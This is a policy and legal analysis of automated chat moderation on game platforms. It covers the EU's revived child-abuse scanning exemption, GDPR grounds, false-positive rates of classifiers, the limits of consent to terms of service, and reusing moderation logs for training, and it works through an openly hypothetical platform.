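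Several attempts to narrow it failed in the same way. EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) lists them:

| Amendment | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Scan only specific suspects | 322 | 255 |
| Don't search for images not already known to be abusive | 345 | 237 |
| Don't search for grooming | 346 | 254 |

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that campaigned against the exemption, points out that more than 100 members were absent and in effect counted as supporters. The only changes to reach 360 votes excluded end-to-end encrypted communications. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* records that a final motion to reject the amended text failed by 276 votes to 286, with 30 abstentions.

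Governments accepted the amended text on 23 July. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026) shows that Hungary voted against it and Belgium abstained. France voted in favour but complained that the wording on encryption was "very broad". The exemption applies from 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028.

### What the revived exemption allows

The exemption is much narrower than its nickname, "Chat Control", suggests. The text in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) lets a provider process messages for the "sole purpose" of detecting, reporting and removing child sexual abuse material and of detecting and reporting grooming. The ordinary confidentiality rules still apply to scanning private messages for anything else, such as racist insults, threats between adults or scams.

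It also excludes audio, so a game company can't use it to justify scanning private voice chat, even to detect grooming. The exclusion of encrypted services covers communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The future tense is there to stop companies from checking a message on the sender's phone just before encrypting it.

A provider that relies on the exemption must meet many conditions, including using the least intrusive technology available and keeping errors as low as possible. Software that scans text must be able to detect only patterns that point to abuse, and must not be able to "deduce the substance of the content". This limit suits a tool that looks for a few warning signs, but is difficult to reconcile with a large language model, which can summarise or answer questions about any conversation it reads. To detect grooming, the software must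 rely on objective risk factors such as a difference in age and the likely involvement of a child.

A person must confirm any suspected grooming, or any image not already known to be abusive, before the provider reports it to the police or a child protection organisation. The provider must tell users that it is relying on the exemption and give them a way to complain. Before it starts scanning, it must also assess the privacy impact and consult its data protection authority, though some providers have an eight-month grace period for this.

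If the scan finds nothing suspicious, the provider must immediately delete the data it processed for the scan. It may keep suspected material for at most 12 months and only for listed purposes, such as reporting it, blocking the account or handling an appeal. The listed purposes include making digital fingerprints of confirmed images but not training a classifier.

The exemption lifts only the confidentiality rule. It expressly provides no legal ground under the GDPR, so even a company scanning for child abuse needs a separate one.

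### The dispute over scanning everyone

Supporters of the exemption argue that abuse of this kind would rarely be discovered without scanning. A child who is being groomed may not realise it, and people who trade abusive images do not report each other. The Commission called proactive scanning "the only way to find out about the abuse". A coalition of 247 children's rights organisations described the lapse in April as a "deeply alarming and irresponsible gap in child protection". Supporters' best evidence is the 58% fall in reports during the earlier gap, which shows that scanning produces a great many reports. However, the figure doesn't measure how many children those reports helped, and much of the fall followed from Facebook's decision to stop scanning.

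Opponents object that the scanning covers everyone, whether or not they are suspected of anything. According to the exemption's own recitals, it interferes with the rights of all users. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, quotes the president of the German Bar Association, Stefan von Raumer, who argues that mass surveillance does not become lawful just because companies carry it out voluntarily. He wants searches to require a judge's order and a specific suspect, and to be limited to known material. Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, reports that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists called on the EU in an open letter to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

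The two sides often argue about different technologies. To find known images, software computes a digital fingerprint, called a hash, of each picture and compares it with a database of fingerprints of confirmed abuse material. This reveals nothing about pictures that don't match. To find new images or grooming, a classifier has to analyze every picture or conversation, and it makes far more mistakes. The July votes reflect this difference, with the amendments against searching for new images and grooming winning more support than the one limiting all scanning to suspects.

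Negotiators are still arguing over the same points in the permanent law. According to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants searches limited to specific users and known material, and approved in advance. The institutions had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. But Reuter reports that, according to a document leaked on 1 December, the Irish presidency of the Council has proposed dropping the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The next round of talks is due on 8 December. If it fails, the temporary exemption continues.

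### Finding a legal ground under the GDPR

A platform that falls outside the ePrivacy Directive, as the invented platform's public lobby probably does, still breaks the law if it has no GDPR ground for its moderation. Fines for this can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three of the GDPR's six grounds are worth considering for most moderation: consent, necessity for a contract, and legitimate interests.

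Companies' terms seem to offer consent as the legal ground for scanning, but it is usually the weakest one. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. If players must accept scanning, advertising and the game's rules with a single click to play, their consent to scanning is not specific and usually not free. Relying on consent is also impractical, because a player who harasses others could withdraw it and the platform would have to stop checking that player's messages.

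Consent can work for an optional feature, such as a tool that a player switches on to check incoming private messages for threats. But the ePrivacy Directive appears to require the sender's consent as well.

Companies have tried to avoid these problems by relying on the contract instead. The GDPR allows processing that is "necessary for the performance of a contract" with the user. In July 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this strictly. It held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to a purpose integral to the contract, and that the company must show it could not provide the main service without that processing. Mentioning the processing in the contract's terms does not meet this test.

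Delivering a message to a teammate easily passes this test. Scanning it for insults is more doubtful, because the game would still run without the scan, though it would be less pleasant. A service marketed to parents as a moderated space for children has a better argument, because moderation is a large part of what it promises. Even then, the platform can rely on the contract ground only for people who have a valid contract with it.

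A company may also process data to comply with a legal obligation, but this ground rarely covers routine scanning. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to handle notices of illegal content and to alert the authorities if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life. It also prohibits imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor everything users post.

This leaves legitimate interests as the usual ground for moderation. A company can rely on this ground instead of consent if it shows, in three steps, that the need for the processing outweighs its effect on the people concerned.

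A platform first has to identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The invented platform can do this easily, because it wants to protect players from harassment and enforce its rules. It probably also wants to keep customers who would otherwise leave, and the Court of Justice accepted in October 2024 that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate.

The platform then has to show that the scanning is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work about as well. The obvious alternative is to wait for complaints, but the low reporting rate in Call of Duty, one user in five, is good evidence that complaints miss a lot. The platform also has to justify each part of the operation separately. Needing to score every lobby message doesn't justify keeping all of them for a year, or letting moderators browse conversations nobody has flagged.

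The last step is to weigh the platform's interest against the users' rights, which depends partly on what users can reasonably expect. Players in a public lobby who see the rules and a notice about automated filtering can expect the platform to check their chat, but friends in a private channel generally don't expect this. The GDPR calls for particular care where the person is a child. In a game, that counts both for and against filtering, because children most need the filter's protection but also have their messages read by it.

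Safeguards can change the result. A platform that deletes unflagged messages within days, hides account names from reviewers and offers quick appeals has a much stronger case for scanning than one that does none of this. Users also have a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the platform must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. It could probably do so for a basic safety filter.

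Passing the test for moderation does not by itself justify other uses of the messages. Training a model on them is a separate purpose and needs its own assessment.

### Sensitive data in ordinary chat

People reveal a lot in chat without being asked. A player who explains that she can't join on Friday night because of the Sabbath has disclosed her religion. The German law firm Härting, writing about AI characters in games, warns that players may also mention their own or other people's sexual orientation, ethnic origin or political opinions. It also warns that some players will be minors.

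The GDPR prohibits processing this kind of information, along with data about health, unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. Those that might help a platform are explicit consent, information that the person has manifestly made public, legal claims, and a substantial public interest set out in legislation. A remark in a lobby is not always manifestly public, because the Court of Justice requires the person to have deliberately chosen to make the information available to an unlimited number of people.

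In the Meta case the Court also held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. Read literally, this would put almost every chat log under the prohibition and make most chat filters illegal.

A more workable reading of the rules on sensitive data comes from the EU data protection authorities' guidelines on video surveillance, which treat footage as sensitive only if someone processes it to deduce sensitive facts. A camera in a hospital car park may film a person in a wheelchair without anyone analysing that person's health. By the same reasoning, a filter that looks for threats and discards everything else would not be processing data about religion just because someone mentions the Sabbath. A classifier that sorts abuse by the victim's religion or sexuality would be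 much harder to defend. No court has applied the video reasoning to chat, so a cautious platform would avoid storing sensitive details it doesn't need or building labels that record them.

The GDPR separately restricts data about criminal offences. In general, only public authorities or companies with specific legal permission may process it. Recording that a user "broke rule 4" is therefore safer than recording that they "committed a criminal threat".

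### Impact assessments and automated penalties

The GDPR requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk for people. Scanning millions of messages a day, many of them from children, almost certainly meets that description. In the assessment, the company must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to users and set out measures to reduce them. If the risk remains high after those measures, the company must consult its data protection authority, which has up to eight weeks to respond and can take another six in complex cases.

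The platform also has to decide how much to let the software do alone. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Replacing a swear word with asterisks doesn't reach that threshold, and a ten-minute mute probably doesn't either. A permanent ban might, particularly if the player loses purchases worth hundreds of euros or earns money by streaming the game.

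In 2024 an Amsterdam court applied Article 22 to a temporary restriction by X's software that made a Dutch researcher's account harder for others to find. The court considered the effect significant because he used the account for his work. A company can automate such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person challenge the decision and have a human review it.

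Having a moderator review the software's flags before a penalty is imposed helps only if the moderator really makes the decision. In a case about credit scores in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The same could apply to a vendor that sends a game publisher a toxicity score, or to a platform whose moderators confirm every flag after a glance, which is tempting when the software produces tens of thousands a day.

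### How many harmless messages the software flags

A formula extends the earlier calculation of false alarms to offences of any rarity. Let *p* be the share of messages that break the rules, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is then

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table applies this to the invented platform's 10 million messages a day, for ordinary rule-breaking and for a much rarer and more serious harm, such as grooming. The classifier for the more serious harm catches the same share of cases but wrongly flags a tenth as many harmless messages.

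| | Ordinary rule-breaking | Grave harm |
|---|---|---|
| Offending messages | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Offending messages a day | 100,000 | 100 |
| Caught (90%) | 90,000 | 90 |
| Missed | 10,000 | 10 |
| Share of harmless messages wrongly flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Wrong flags a day | 99,000 | About 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 48% | 0.9% |

Whether 99,000 wrong flags a day are proportionate depends on what the platform does with them. A talkative player who sends 100 harmless messages a day will have about one of them flagged. Having a word masked is a small annoyance, but a platform that suspends anyone with three flags in a week will suspend this player by about the third day.

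For the grave harm, the better classifier gives a worse result, with about 111 false alarms for every real case. If the platform sent every flagged message to the police, the 90 real cases would be hard to find and thousands of innocent people would come under suspicion. If moderators check each message first, at a minute apiece, the work takes 168 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. A large company can afford that. The moderators would protect users from false reports, but they would also read about 10,000 harmless messages every day, many of them private and some intimate.

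Improving the classifier would help, but it would have to improve enormously. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 111,000.

Searching fewer messages often makes a larger share of the flags correct. Suppose the platform runs the grooming classifier only on conversations between adults and children who don't know each other, and that these make up 1% of messages but contain 80 of the 100 harmful ones. The classifier then flags 72 harmful messages and about 100 harmless ones, so 42% of its flags are correct. But the platform misses 28 harmful messages a day instead of 10, and it needs to know its users' ages, which means collecting more data about everyone. Anyone assessing proportionality has to weigh these trade-offs, and needs figures for *p*, *r* and *f* from the platform's own chat to do so.

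### What companies and researchers have measured

Published figures are incomplete and measure different things. The calculation requires a false positive rate, such as Roblox's 1% for voice. Yang and colleagues instead tested how well ToxBuster, the classifier built with Ubisoft, identified players when it reviewed matches after play. It flagged 82.1% of the players whom others had reported for their chat, and 90% of its flags were correct. This is a good result, but the software had many lines of chat from a whole match to judge each player by, so the 90% may not hold for flags on single messages.

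Test data can also make a classifier look better than it will be in use. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen, 2025) compared several methods on chat from the game Dota 2, in which about 32% of the messages were toxic. If a classifier caught 90% of toxic messages and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, about 98% of its flags on that data would be correct. On the invented platform, where 1% of messages break the rules, fewer than half of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

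Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen found that DistilBERT, a small language model they trained further for this task, offered the best balance of accuracy and cost. The larger models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, took 700 to 1,100 milliseconds per message, compared with under 10 for the simplest classifiers. Both are now old, and newer models are far more capable. A more lasting problem is that the two large models judged only 100 messages, about 68 of them harmless, so each harmless message wrongly flagged would raise the measured false positive rate by about 1.5 percentage points. Telling a rate of 1% from one of 0.1% would take thousands of harmless messages from real traffic.

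The error rate is very different for known abuse images. Hany Farid, who helped develop the widely used matching tool PhotoDNA, told the US Congress in 2019 that its error rate was about one in 50 billion. At that rate, a service checking 10 million pictures a day would get one false match about every 14 years. This is a developer's estimate of how often the software confuses two pictures, and it doesn't count pictures that someone wrongly added to the database.

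Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,000 reports from the US clearing house in 2024, and nearly half of them described nothing criminal under German law. Not all of those were software errors, because American companies also report material that is illegal in the United States but not in Germany. The reports also covered more than private messages. Still, the figures suggest that the whole system can be inaccurate even when its matching tool is very accurate, particularly once companies add classifiers for new images and text.

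Official reports have not yet filled the gap. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and a leading opponent of the scanning, quotes the Commission's 2025 evaluation of the exemption, which says that "available data are insufficient" to judge proportionality. He says the evaluation also found significant error rates. The Digital Services Act requires companies to publish the error rates of their automated moderation, but these reports mostly concern public content. Google's *EU DSA Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), for instance, covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube.

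Providers that use the revived exemption have to publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology, and the first reports are due by the end of January 2027.

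## Whether accepting the terms is a real choice

A platform can comply with American and European law even if none of its players made a decision about their chat. American courts judge consent by what a reasonable user would have understood, and European law accepts legitimate interests in place of consent. Legal compliance doesn't settle whether clicking "I accept" gives the platform moral permission.

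Whether accepting the terms is a real choice matters because consent can make an otherwise wrongful act harmless. The philosopher Heidi Hurd writes that it turns "a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". The law professor Daniel Solove quotes her in *Murky Consent* (2024) and argues that most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction and shouldn't have this power.

The argument that accepting the terms amounts to consent has five premises:

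1. The platform told the user what it would do with the messages.
2. The user understood this.
3. The user could have refused at a reasonable cost.
4. The user agreed to this particular use of the messages.
5. The user was entitled to agree for everyone whose details appear in the chat.

If any of these is false, the click may still count for something, but it can't justify the use by itself.

### What players know when they click

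Platforms usually tell users about monitoring on a page that the sign-up screen links to. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested how many people look at such pages. They asked 543 undergraduates to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop, and 74% used a "quick join" button to accept the privacy policy without opening it. The policy would have taken about 30 minutes to read, but half of those who opened it spent no more than 14 seconds on it.

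Every student then saw the terms of service, where the researchers had hidden two clauses. One allowed NameDrop to share data with the US National Security Agency, and the other required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Of the students, 93% agreed to the terms and 98% missed the clauses.

In *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated their experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. Of these, 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, and 83.4% accepted terms that obliged users to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ". Yet older people say they are more careful, and in a 2019 survey 65% of those over 50 said that they read privacy policies.

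These participants had less reason to be careful than real customers. The older group believed they were reviewing a website before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards. No court would enforce a clause about kidneys, either. But real customers seem to read even less. In a study of over 48,000 visitors to software companies' websites, fewer than 0.2% opened the terms.

Reading the terms doesn't guarantee understanding them. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of six generative AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood in November 2025. Two people answered the same 59 questions about each service's terms. In 86 cases, about a quarter of the total, they recorded different answers or one recorded something the other had not. They worked from written guidance and examples, which ordinary customers don't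 have. Finding the right document was sometimes difficult too. For example, the link to the terms of Microsoft's Copilot led to a marketing page.

Privacy policies are also getting harder to read. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that they have become longer and more complex over more than 20 years and now require a substantially higher reading level. Pandit and colleagues cite a study of 11 generative AI companies which found that their privacy policies had grown longer and vaguer.

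Shorter notices would help, but they leave out important information. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) describes this as a "transparency paradox", in which a notice simple enough to understand omits the details that determine how a practice affects people, but including them would confuse even sophisticated users. "We check chat to keep you safe" is easy to understand, but a player who reads it won't learn that three annotators may read the message next spring.

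The paradox is less serious for scanning than for training. A company can explain in one sentence that software checks every message and staff read some of them, and a player can understand that without knowing how a classifier works. The effects of training depend on what the company later builds, which it may not know yet.

### The cost of saying no

A player who dislikes the monitoring clause can usually refuse it only by not playing. Giving up a game is a smaller sacrifice than giving up email, but may still be a large one for a teenager whose friends all meet there. Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argues that the burden of staying out of social and commercial life may be "exacting enough to call into question how freely these choices are made".

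Refusing terms also becomes harder after sign-up. Someone who has played for five years and spent several hundred euros on items has much more to lose by rejecting new terms than a newcomer does. Companies reserve the right to change their terms. Solove cites a review of 122 leading websites, all of which had such a clause.

In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, Richards and Hartzog (2019) distinguish three defects of consent, which can be unwitting, coerced or incapacitated. On the invented platform, consent would be unwitting if the player never saw the clause, coerced if refusing it meant losing friends and purchases, and incapacitated if the player was a child too young to judge it, and all three could be true of a single click.

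Terms can be fair even if players lose a lot by refusing them. A platform can reasonably require everyone in a public lobby to accept the filter, because the filter protects the other people there. It can also make refusing easier by letting players turn chat off and keep playing, although this is a poor option in a team game. Requiring players to agree to university research or a vendor's product development before they can play is much harder to justify.

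### Which use the player agreed to

People usually share information with a particular audience and purpose in mind. Nissenbaum built her theory of privacy, contextual integrity, on this observation. In this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the kind of information, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it and on what conditions. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but would be outraged if the doctor sent them to the patient's employer.

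Strangers see an insult posted in a public lobby, and most players would expect a moderator to read it too, to enforce the lobby's rules. They would be less likely to expect an annotator to read it months later to label training data, and less likely still to expect a university researcher to read it. A single acceptance of the terms does not distinguish between these readers or their purposes.

One difficulty with the theory is that norms follow practice. If every game company scans private messages for long enough, players will come to expect it. Courts face a similar difficulty when they rely on reasonable expectations. The *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2023), from the American privacy group EPIC in the Calhoun case, called this concern widely shared. Nissenbaum's answer is to judge a new practice by whether it serves the purposes and values of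 its setting, not only by whether people are used to it. This test gives a fairly clear result for a harassment filter in a game lobby, but it is less helpful for chatbots, because people use them for many purposes, from making spreadsheets to coping with grief.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, measured how much chatbot users care who receives information about them. They built software that showed people what a language model could conclude about them from their exported ChatGPT histories, such as stress at work from a request for help with a sick note. Eighteen regular users rated 215 such conclusions about themselves. Most were curious rather than upset, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. The table gives their average comfort, out of 5, with three uses of the conclusions.

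| Who would use the conclusion, and for what | All conclusions | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot company, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Outside software, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

One participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Others objected when it treated a class assignment as a lasting personal interest.

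The study was small, and its participants were younger and more familiar with AI than most people. Each recipient came with a different purpose, so the ratings can't show whether people objected to the recipient or the purpose. Monteiro and colleagues also didn't ask about moderators reading chats or about training a classifier. Still, the same people gave quite different answers about the same information depending on who would use it and why, so a single yes to everything is a poor record of what they want.

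AI companies nevertheless tend to ask users for a single yes. In five of the six sets of terms that Pandit and colleagues examined, the company said it would train on users' conversations unless they opted out. Other researchers found that Google, the exception, had put this in its privacy policy instead. Under Anthropic's terms, the company would still train on an opted-out user's conversation if the user rated an answer in it with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

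Solove uses AI training as an example of something a company should not be able to authorise by changing its privacy notice. He argues that if users wouldn't reasonably expect the training, adding a sentence about it isn't enough, even if the company makes everyone click to accept.

### A friend's illness in team chat

A player on the invented platform types to four teammates, "Can't do Friday, driving Marta to chemo." Marta is a friend who has never played the game.

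Suppose the platform displayed a short notice about scanning and training, and the player read it, understood it, could easily have said no, and agreed to both uses. The first four premises are true, but the fifth is false, because the player had no authority to agree for Marta. She may have been happy for the teammates to know why her friend was busy, but she might not accept annotators reading about her cancer.

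Requiring Marta's consent would be unworkable. People constantly mention their friends and relatives, and no messaging service could operate if each of them had to approve the message first. But the player still has no authority over her information, so the platform needs a reason other than consent to justify processing the message.

How good that reason has to be depends on what happens to the message. If the classifier scores it as harmless and the platform deletes it a few days later, no one at the company has learned anything about Marta. If the message enters the kept sample of 2 million, annotators may read it, and her first name and illness, together with the sender's account, may be enough to identify her. Even if only one message in 10,000 mentions another person's health, the sample would contain 200 such messages.

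Barocas and Nissenbaum describe another way one person's consent can affect someone else. The American retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who had joined its baby shower registry, then looked for the same patterns among its other customers to work out who was probably pregnant, even though these women had told Target nothing. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the tyranny of the minority, because what a few people choose to disclose exposes everyone who resembles them.

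A game company could do the same with chat. For *Assessing the Impact of Personality on Affective States from Video Game Communication* (2023), Kashani, Pfau and Seif El-Nasr obtained informed consent from student players, gave them a personality questionnaire and labelled the emotions in 3,748 lines of their chat. They reported, for instance, that players prone to anxiety expressed anger more often. With only 11 players and 35 personality scores, some close fits would appear by chance, so the results are weak evidence. But if a larger study confirmed such a link, a company could use it to estimate the personalities of players who had never filled in a questionnaire, including any who had refused to take part in the study.

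This objection is much weaker against an ordinary harassment filter, because a model trained on volunteers' data to recognize insults doesn't reveal anyone else's pregnancy or personality.

### Justifying monitoring without consent

The best defence of monitoring is that players who see a list of rules in a lobby can expect someone to enforce them, and that people who face threats or racist abuse benefit when software stops the message before it arrives. Neither reason depends on players having clicked to accept the terms.

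Letting everyone opt out of the filter would undermine it. Suppose 2% of the invented platform's users opted out, and they sent 40% of the offending messages. The classifier would then catch 54,000 offending messages a day instead of 90,000. The proportions are made up, but people who intend to harass others have the most to gain from opting out. The people they harass would lose protection without having agreed to it.

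Protecting other people is therefore a better reason for a basic filter than consent is. Unlike consent, it justifies only what the protection requires. It can justify checking a lobby for threats and keeping the evidence while someone appeals, but not keeping harmless conversations in case a researcher wants them. Scanning private messages between adults for mild insults is harder to justify, since the recipient can block the sender.

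Many critics of consent would accept this approach. Mark Lemley, another law professor, writes in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* that privacy scholars are abandoning notice and consent "in droves". Barocas and Nissenbaum compare data privacy with medical research, where an ethics board has usually judged a project before any patient sees the consent form, so the patient's signature is one protection among several. They argue that in data privacy, consent and anonymity have had to provide all the protection.

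Solove would not abandon consent completely, because the government would then have to decide nearly every use of personal data, including uses that people want. He proposes treating most privacy consent as "murky", a weak and limited licence that comes with four duties. The company must:

- ask in a way that suits the risk;
- respect users' reasonable expectations;
- put their interests before its own;
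- avoid exposing them or society to unreasonable risk.

The hypothetical platform's lobby filter would probably satisfy these duties, but selling the chat to a firm that predicts which players will spend the most would violate at least two of them.

Companies would complain that they could never be sure their users' consent was valid. Solove considers this uncertainty an advantage because it would make them careful. That is plausible for a large company with a legal department, but a five-person studio might just guess. Solove also concedes that the duties would achieve little without strict enforcement, since companies would otherwise decide for themselves what was reasonable.

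In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) reject tolerating consent that isn't real. They would require companies to produce reliable evidence that a person understood the important terms, much as employers test staff at the end of an online training course. They report that their preliminary experiments suggest this is feasible. Such a test would make the second premise true for everyone who passed it, but the player in Marta's case could pass and still have no right to agree for her.

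### Notice, opt-in and opt-out

A platform that wants better consent can put a notice where people chat, ask separately for permission, or let users opt out.

A notice beside the chat box might read, "Software checks this chat. Staff may read flagged messages." Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to text in front of them than to a link. In a 2013 experiment that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe, almost 80% of participants who got a link to a policy accepted the policy without opening it. Those who saw the 451-word text directly spent close to a minute on it, perhaps enough to read half. The notice has to be short, and it should appear when a player first enters a channel or when the practice changes, because people soon ignore a message they see every day. Such a notice informs players without giving them a choice, which suits a filter that everyone has to accept.

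With a separate opt-in, the platform asks on a separate screen whether it may use a player's messages for a purpose such as university research. The setting is off until the player turns it on, and the game works the same either way. This makes the request easy to refuse and ties the agreement to a particular use. According to Richards and Hartzog, digital consent is most valid when people face such choices rarely, can vividly imagine the possible harm and have a reason to take the decision seriously. A question asked once a year meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because "we may use your data to improve our models" doesn't help players imagine any harm. "A researcher may read messages you sent to friends" is more honest and easier to picture.

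Opt-ins have drawbacks too. Corren, a legal scholar, argues that regulators should count the burden that consent requests place on individuals, as they count the burden of regulation on companies. Solove adds that recorded consent can make a company bolder in using the data, even if the user only clicked to get rid of a pop-up, as many people do with cookie banners. The invented platform would also lose most of its data if few people agreed. If 5% of the 100,000 people in its sample opted in, it would keep about 100,000 messages, of which roughly 1,000 broke the rules. It would probably have fewer rule-breaking messages than that, since people who harass others have little reason to volunteer.

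An opt-out keeps far more data than an opt-in, mostly because people leave settings alone, and someone who never found the setting has not agreed by leaving it on. Monteiro and colleagues found that a single switch doesn't match what users want, since someone may accept a use by the company and reject the same use by an advertiser. An opt-out is easiest to defend for a low-risk use close to what players already expect, if the platform tells them about it clearly and the switch actually stops the use.

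| Remedy | What it improves | Main weakness | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice beside the chat | Whether players know and understand | Gives no choice | The basic safety filter |
| Separate opt-in | Cost of refusing, agreement to a particular use | Few may agree, and frequent requests become a nuisance | Outside research, a vendor's own products |
| Opt-out | Cost of refusing, for those who find the setting | Treats inattention as agreement | Low-risk uses close to moderation |

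None of these remedies gives Marta a choice, because she sees neither the notice nor the settings. A notice might lead the player to write "busy Friday" instead, and an opt-in would keep the message out of the research sample if the player declined. If the player agrees, Marta's privacy depends on whether the platform deletes the message or removes her details before anyone reads it.

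## Reusing moderation logs to train classifiers

The invented platform collected its 2 million stored messages to enforce its rules. If training a classifier is part of enforcement, the platform can train on the messages under its existing purpose. If training is a new purpose, European law requires a separate justification, and in the United States the platform may not be able to rely on terms it wrote after players typed the messages.

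### Is training part of moderation?

There is a reasonable case for reusing moderation logs to train classifiers. A filter has to learn from examples, and it slowly gets worse unless someone retrains it, because players keep inventing new insults and new spellings of old ones.

The argument against reusing moderation logs for training is that training affects the sender differently than moderation does. The message is kept longer and is usually shown to annotators, who have no decision to make about the sender.

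A platform can avoid much of this argument by naming training as a purpose from the start. The GDPR allows a company to collect data for several purposes, as long as each is specific and explicit. If players learned at sign-up that their messages would train the abuse filter, training is one of the original purposes. It still needs a legal ground, but the platform doesn't have to show that it is compatible with moderation. The wording has to be fairly precise. In 2013 the EU's data protection authorities listed "improving users' experience" and "future research" among purposes that are usually too vague, and "improving our services" is no more specific.

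The closest ruling from the EU's Court of Justice concerns Digi, a Hungarian internet provider. After a server failure, Digi copied customers' details into a test database to find and correct errors. It forgot to delete the copy, and an ethical hacker later accessed it. In October 2022 the Court held that testing and fixing the system could be compatible with the original purpose, because it had a concrete link to providing the service, but that keeping the copy after the tests ended was unlawful. A platform that retrains its filter can make a similar argument, but under the same ruling it has to delete the training sample when it has finished with it.

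### The compatibility test applied to three uses

If the platform never mentioned training, it has to apply the five-factor test in Article 6(4) of the GDPR, unless it gets consent or a specific law permits the new use. Suppose the platform is considering three uses of its sample: a better abuse filter for its own chat, a general chatbot, and a moderation tool to license to other game companies.

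The first factor is the link between the original purpose and the new one. The abuse filter has the closest link because it does the same job on the same platform. The licensed tool also does that job, but for another company's players and to earn the platform revenue. A general chatbot has almost no connection to the reason the platform kept the messages.

The next factor is the context in which the platform collected the data, including its relationship with users and what they would reasonably expect. A player who has seen the lobby rules may well expect the platform to train its filter on the insults the filter catches. Few players would expect their messages to help a rival game's publisher, and fewer still would expect them to be used to train a chatbot in conversation.

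All three cases use the same sample, which contains remarks about health and religion and many messages from children. But some uses depend on these details more than others. An abuse filter works about as well if someone first removes every mention of chemotherapy. A chatbot's developer has more reason to keep the natural flow of a conversation, including its personal details.

The consequences for players differ more. With the filter, annotators read some messages and future decisions about players become more accurate, and these are the main effects. A chatbot could repeat something from its training data to strangers. The licensed tool also affects people who never used the platform, and the platform has little control over how harshly its customers act on a score.

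The last factor is safeguards, such as replacing account names with codes, limiting who can read the sample and setting a date for deleting it. Safeguards can decide a close case, but they can't make two unrelated purposes related. The GDPR doesn't assign weights to the five factors, so the results below are judgements about public lobby chat.

| Use | Compatible with moderation? | What matters most |
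|---|---|---|
| Better abuse filter | Probably | The close link, if the platform limits the sample and deletes it afterwards |
| Tool licensed to other companies | Doubtful | Players don't expect it, and the benefit goes elsewhere |
| General chatbot | Probably not | No real link to enforcing the rules |

A platform that passes the test must still tell players about the new purpose before using their messages for it. If it fails, it can ask players for consent, or it can announce the new purpose and collect new messages for it on a valid legal ground.

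### When legitimate interests can support training

Asking 100,000 people for consent would leave the platform with only a small part of its sample, so most companies that train on users' data in Europe rely on legitimate interests. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities confirmed that this ground can support the development of AI models, but a company still has to go through the usual three steps of interest, necessity and balancing for each model.

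The chat logs are much less necessary for training a chatbot than for training an abuse filter. The platform's whole sample comes to about 6.4 million words, assuming 3.2 words a message, the average in Ubisoft's Rainbow Six Siege data. Developers train general chatbots on trillions of words, so the sample would add practically nothing to the model's abilities. It might teach the chatbot to sound like a gamer, but paid volunteers could supply chat for that instead.

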